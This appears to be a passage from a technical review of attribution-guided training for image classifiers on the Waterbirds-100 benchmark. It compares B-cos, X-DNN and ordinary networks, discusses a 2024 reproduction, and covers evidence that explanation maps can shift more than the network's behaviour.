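The bird and background tasks differ only in how the answers are marked, so every mixed image that the unguided B-cos network gets wrong in one task counts as right in the other. On landbirds on water, it scores 37.2 per cent in the bird task and 62.8 per cent in the background task, which add up to 100. On waterbirds on land, the scores are 43.4 and 56.6 per cent. The network uses both the bird and the background, but it relies on the background more often.

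Rao and colleagues supplied the information missing from the labels by using bounding boxes on a random 1 per cent of the training images, or about 48. The mask covers the inside of each box for the bird task and everything outside it for the background task.

They also removed the mixed images from the validation set, so that they could not choose a model by its performance on the cases they wanted to test. This makes the experiment more realistic, because someone who doesn't know about a shortcut is unlikely to have collected images that break it.

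### The B-cos results and the reproduction

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the B-cos network guided at the input, with the results of the 2024 reproduction beside the original ones.

| Task and loss | Waterbirds on land, 2023 | Waterbirds on land, 2024 | All test images, 2023 | All test images, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no guidance | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 40.5 | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 65.4 |
| Bird, Energy | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 55.0 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 72.4 |
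| Bird, L1 | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 52.1 | 69.5 ± 0.2 | 70.1 |
| Background, no guidance | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 59.5 | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 83.3 |
| Background, Energy | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 63.1 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 84.8 |
| Background, L1 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 57.2 | 82.2 ± 0.9 | 83.7 |

The guided results from 2023 are averages over four runs, which combine two random seeds with two random choices of annotated images. The unguided results are averages over two runs. Sauter and colleagues ran each experiment once.

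Energy improved every score in both studies. L1 improved all but one, the reproduction's accuracy on waterbirds on land in the background task, which fell from 59.5 to 57.2 per cent. Sauter and colleagues rewrote the experiment from the paper's description because the published code did not include it, so the agreement between the studies is unlikely to come from a quirk in the original code.

The two studies differ more on overall accuracy in the bird task, which Energy raised by 2.5 points in 2023 and by 7.0 in 2024. Waterbirds on land make up 11 per cent of the test set, so they account for about 1.6 of the 7.0 points. Accuracy on the matched images was already close to 99 per cent, so most of the rest must come from landbirds on water, a group that Sauter and colleagues don't report separately.

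### The larger group of mixed images

The main results table in the 2023 study also leaves out landbirds on water. It reports waterbirds on land as the "worst group", which Petryk and colleagues say they usually are on this dataset. In the bird task, however, the B-cos network does worse on landbirds on water. In the appendix, Energy raised accuracy on this group only from 37.2 to 40.4 per cent, and accuracy with L1 was 37.0 per cent.

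Guidance with 48 boxes weakened the B-cos network's reliance on the background but left most of it in place. Energy raised the network's accuracy on mixed images, averaged across the two mixed groups and weighted by their size, from about 39 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The network was right on more than 96 per cent of matched images, and a network that ignored the background would do about as well on the mixed ones.

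The appendix also covers the other two types of network. Because an answer that is right in one task is wrong in the other, all the results fit on one scale, the percentage of mixed images that a network classifies by the bird. This is the accuracy in the bird task and 100 minus the accuracy in the background task. Each cell below gives the percentage after guidance towards the background, without guidance, and after guidance towards the bird, all with the Energy loss.

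| Network and guided layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 29.8 / 37.2 / 40.4 | 37.2 / 43.4 / 56.1 |
| B-cos, last convolutional | 29.9 / 37.2 / 41.0 | 39.8 / 43.4 / 53.1 |
| X-DNN, input | 32.4 / 39.8 / 47.0 | 36.1 / 38.6 / 49.2 |
| X-DNN, last convolutional | 34.7 / 39.8 / 42.5 | 37.7 / 38.6 / 54.2 |
| Ordinary, input | 49.3 / 39.6 / 42.4 | 47.6 / 53.7 / 47.9 |
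| Ordinary, last convolutional | 40.6 / 39.6 / 56.1 | 43.5 / 53.7 / 60.7 |

If guidance works as intended, the numbers in a cell rise from left to right, and they do in every cell for the B-cos network and the X-DNN. The outer two numbers make a particularly fair comparison because the two guided networks had the same training images, labels and amount of annotation. Only the mask differed, so it must have pushed the networks in opposite directions.

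The ordinary network's overall accuracy in the bird task rose from 70.8 to 78.1 per cent, the highest of any network, when it was guided towards the bird at its last convolutional layer. When it was guided at its input, the direction of the guidance made almost no difference. It classified 47.9 per cent of waterbirds on land by the bird when the mask covered the bird, and 47.6 per cent when the mask covered the background. Its overall accuracy in the background task fell from 78.1 to 75.1 per cent with Energy and to 73.7 per cent with L1.

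These differences come with a wide spread, which is 2.6 points for the ordinary network's best result and reaches 10.4 for single groups. The X-DNN's overall gain in the bird task with Energy at the input, from 69.1 to 73.1 per cent, has a spread of 3.4 points. With four runs for each setting, the general direction of the results is more trustworthy than the ranking of the networks. Still, someone who chose a network by its input-layer maps on VOC would have picked the B-cos network and missed the largest correction on Waterbirds.

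### Maps that move further than the behaviour

The main objection to guidance is that a network may keep using a shortcut that no longer appears in its maps. With gradient maps, one possible cause is saturation. Suppose a coloured patch raises a class score only up to a limit. Once the score reaches that limit, the gradient at the patch is zero, although removing the patch would still lower the score. A network trained to have small gradients on the patch could therefore learn to respond to it strongly enough to reach the limit.

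Petryk and colleagues found, on Waterbirds-100 itself, that a network's maps can change without a similar change in its behaviour. They hid random parts of each image, recorded the effect on the output, and measured how often the resulting map peaked on the bird. Giving more weight to the rarer class in training raised accuracy on the worst group only from 34.3 to 34.8 per cent, but cut the share of maps that peaked on the bird from 46 to 26 per cent. Someone judging by the maps alone would have concluded that the network had become much more reliant on the background.

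Petryk and colleagues' method uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to find the region that matches phrases such as "a photo of a bird", and then penalises the classifier's gradients outside that region. It raised accuracy on the worst group to 56.7 per cent and the share of peaks on the bird to 59 per cent, averaged over ten runs, without using boxes. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because Petryk and colleagues tuned their settings on validation images that included mixed pairs.

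Dembinsky and colleagues published the most thorough test of the objection in November 2026. They planted three kinds of shortcut in pictures of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with five runs for each guided setting.

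Two of their losses act on the attribution map, one by penalising attribution outside the object and the other by rewarding similarity between the map and the object's outline. Two more use the same outlines to change the training images. One trains the network to classify the object without its background, and the other to be uncertain when the object is missing.

The attribution losses raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Training on object-only images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each loss by accuracy on the same test, so these gains are, if anything, too high.

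Rao and colleagues also tested the trained networks on the object alone and on the shortcut alone. Object-only training shifted the networks most clearly from the shortcut to the object, especially for the coloured square and for backgrounds that closely matched the label. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is removed.

The improvement in the maps depended on how Dembinsky and colleagues computed them. They used plain gradients in training, and maps from related gradient methods also improved. Maps from methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes improved less, and less consistently. If the networks had simply switched from the shortcut to the object, one would expect the change to appear in both groups of maps.

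In one case, where a coloured square matched 95 per cent of the labels, combining all four losses improved the ResNet-18's accuracy, increased its use of the object and shifted its maps towards the object. But the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's answer when removed. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanations had shifted more than the network's behaviour. The network still responded to the square, which the unguided maps had correctly highlighted.

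This evidence applies to the 2023 method only with qualifications, because Dembinsky and colleagues guided plain gradients and tested neither the Energy loss nor B-cos networks. Their penalty on attribution outside the object is similar to the Energy loss, however. It appears to equal one minus the share of attribution inside the object, except that it counts absolute values and the Energy loss counts only positive ones. The kind of attribution map is therefore a larger untested difference than the formula applied to it.

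*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar separation with a method that needs no bounding boxes. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour, with an extra loss that required the attribution map of a flipped or cropped scan to match the flipped or cropped map of the original. The share of attribution on the tumour rose from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent, but of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used a single random seed and did not guide the maps towards the tumours, so its result bears more on how to judge explanations than on whether guidance works.

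### How far the 2023 results answer the objection

Waterbirds-100 measures how a network classifies images, so a different explanation map alone can't improve the results. The gains in accuracy for waterbirds on land therefore show that the network's behaviour changed. The evidence is especially strong for the B-cos network and the X-DNN, because the two masks had opposite effects on them.

The gains don't establish that the maps reliably show how much a network's behaviour has changed. Rao and colleagues published example maps for Waterbirds but no EPG scores, so nobody can compare how much the maps changed with how much the behaviour changed. In their examples, some guided networks still focus on the wrong part of the image and give the wrong answer, so the map and the behaviour agree at least in those cases.

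The gains also do not show that an attribution loss is the best use of the boxes, because Rao and colleagues did not try hiding the background in their 48 annotated images. Object-only training did well for Dembinsky and colleagues when the background was easy to separate from the object, as it is in Waterbirds.

B-cos networks provide a different answer to the objection because their contributions add up exactly to the output. If the saturated patch accounts for part of the score, that part has to appear somewhere in the map, so the trick with the patch doesn't work on these networks.

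The effect of a background patch may not show up on that patch, though, because the weight on each pixel depends on the whole image. A network could compute a number from the bird and multiply it by 1 if the background is water and by 0 if it is land. For a waterbird on water, an exact map can assign the whole score to the bird, because the background acts only through the weight. Moving the bird to land would still reduce the score to zero. An exact map therefore rules out only some ways of hiding a shortcut, and only a test with changed backgrounds can show whether the network still relies on one. In that test, the guided B-cos network still classified most mixed images by the background.

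### Teaching a second network with the maps

The Saarbrücken group later used its guided networks to train others. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, studied knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". They added a term that also rewards the student for producing similar attribution maps:

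total loss = distillation loss + λ × (1 − similarity of the two maps)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, each treated as a list of numbers. The student needs no boxes because the teacher's map replaces them.

For Waterbirds-100, the teacher was an ordinary ResNet-50 that the 2023 study had guided towards the bird, and the student was a ResNet-18. The student was trained only on matched images, where a teacher that uses the bird and a student that uses the background give nearly the same answers. Training the student only to copy those answers therefore does little to make it use the bird instead of the background.

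The table shows the students' accuracy on mixed images.

| Training | Answers only | Answers and maps |
|---|---|---|
| 700 passes through the data | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| With blended pairs of images added | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| With blended images and five times as long | 37.9% | 47.7% |

On matched images, the same change added less than two points. On mixed images, four other student designs also improved, by 10 to 14 points. These gains are further evidence that training on maps can change behaviour, since Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave both students the same images and teacher. Unlike the 2023 study, they selected models using validation images that included mixed pairs, which probably makes their absolute figures somewhat optimistic.

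In the longest training, a rival method that matches the networks' internal features passed on the correction better than matching maps did, reaching 49.3 per cent. *Good Teachers Explain* reports in its appendix that the teacher itself classified only 61.2 per cent of the mixed images correctly, against 99.0 per cent of the matched ones.
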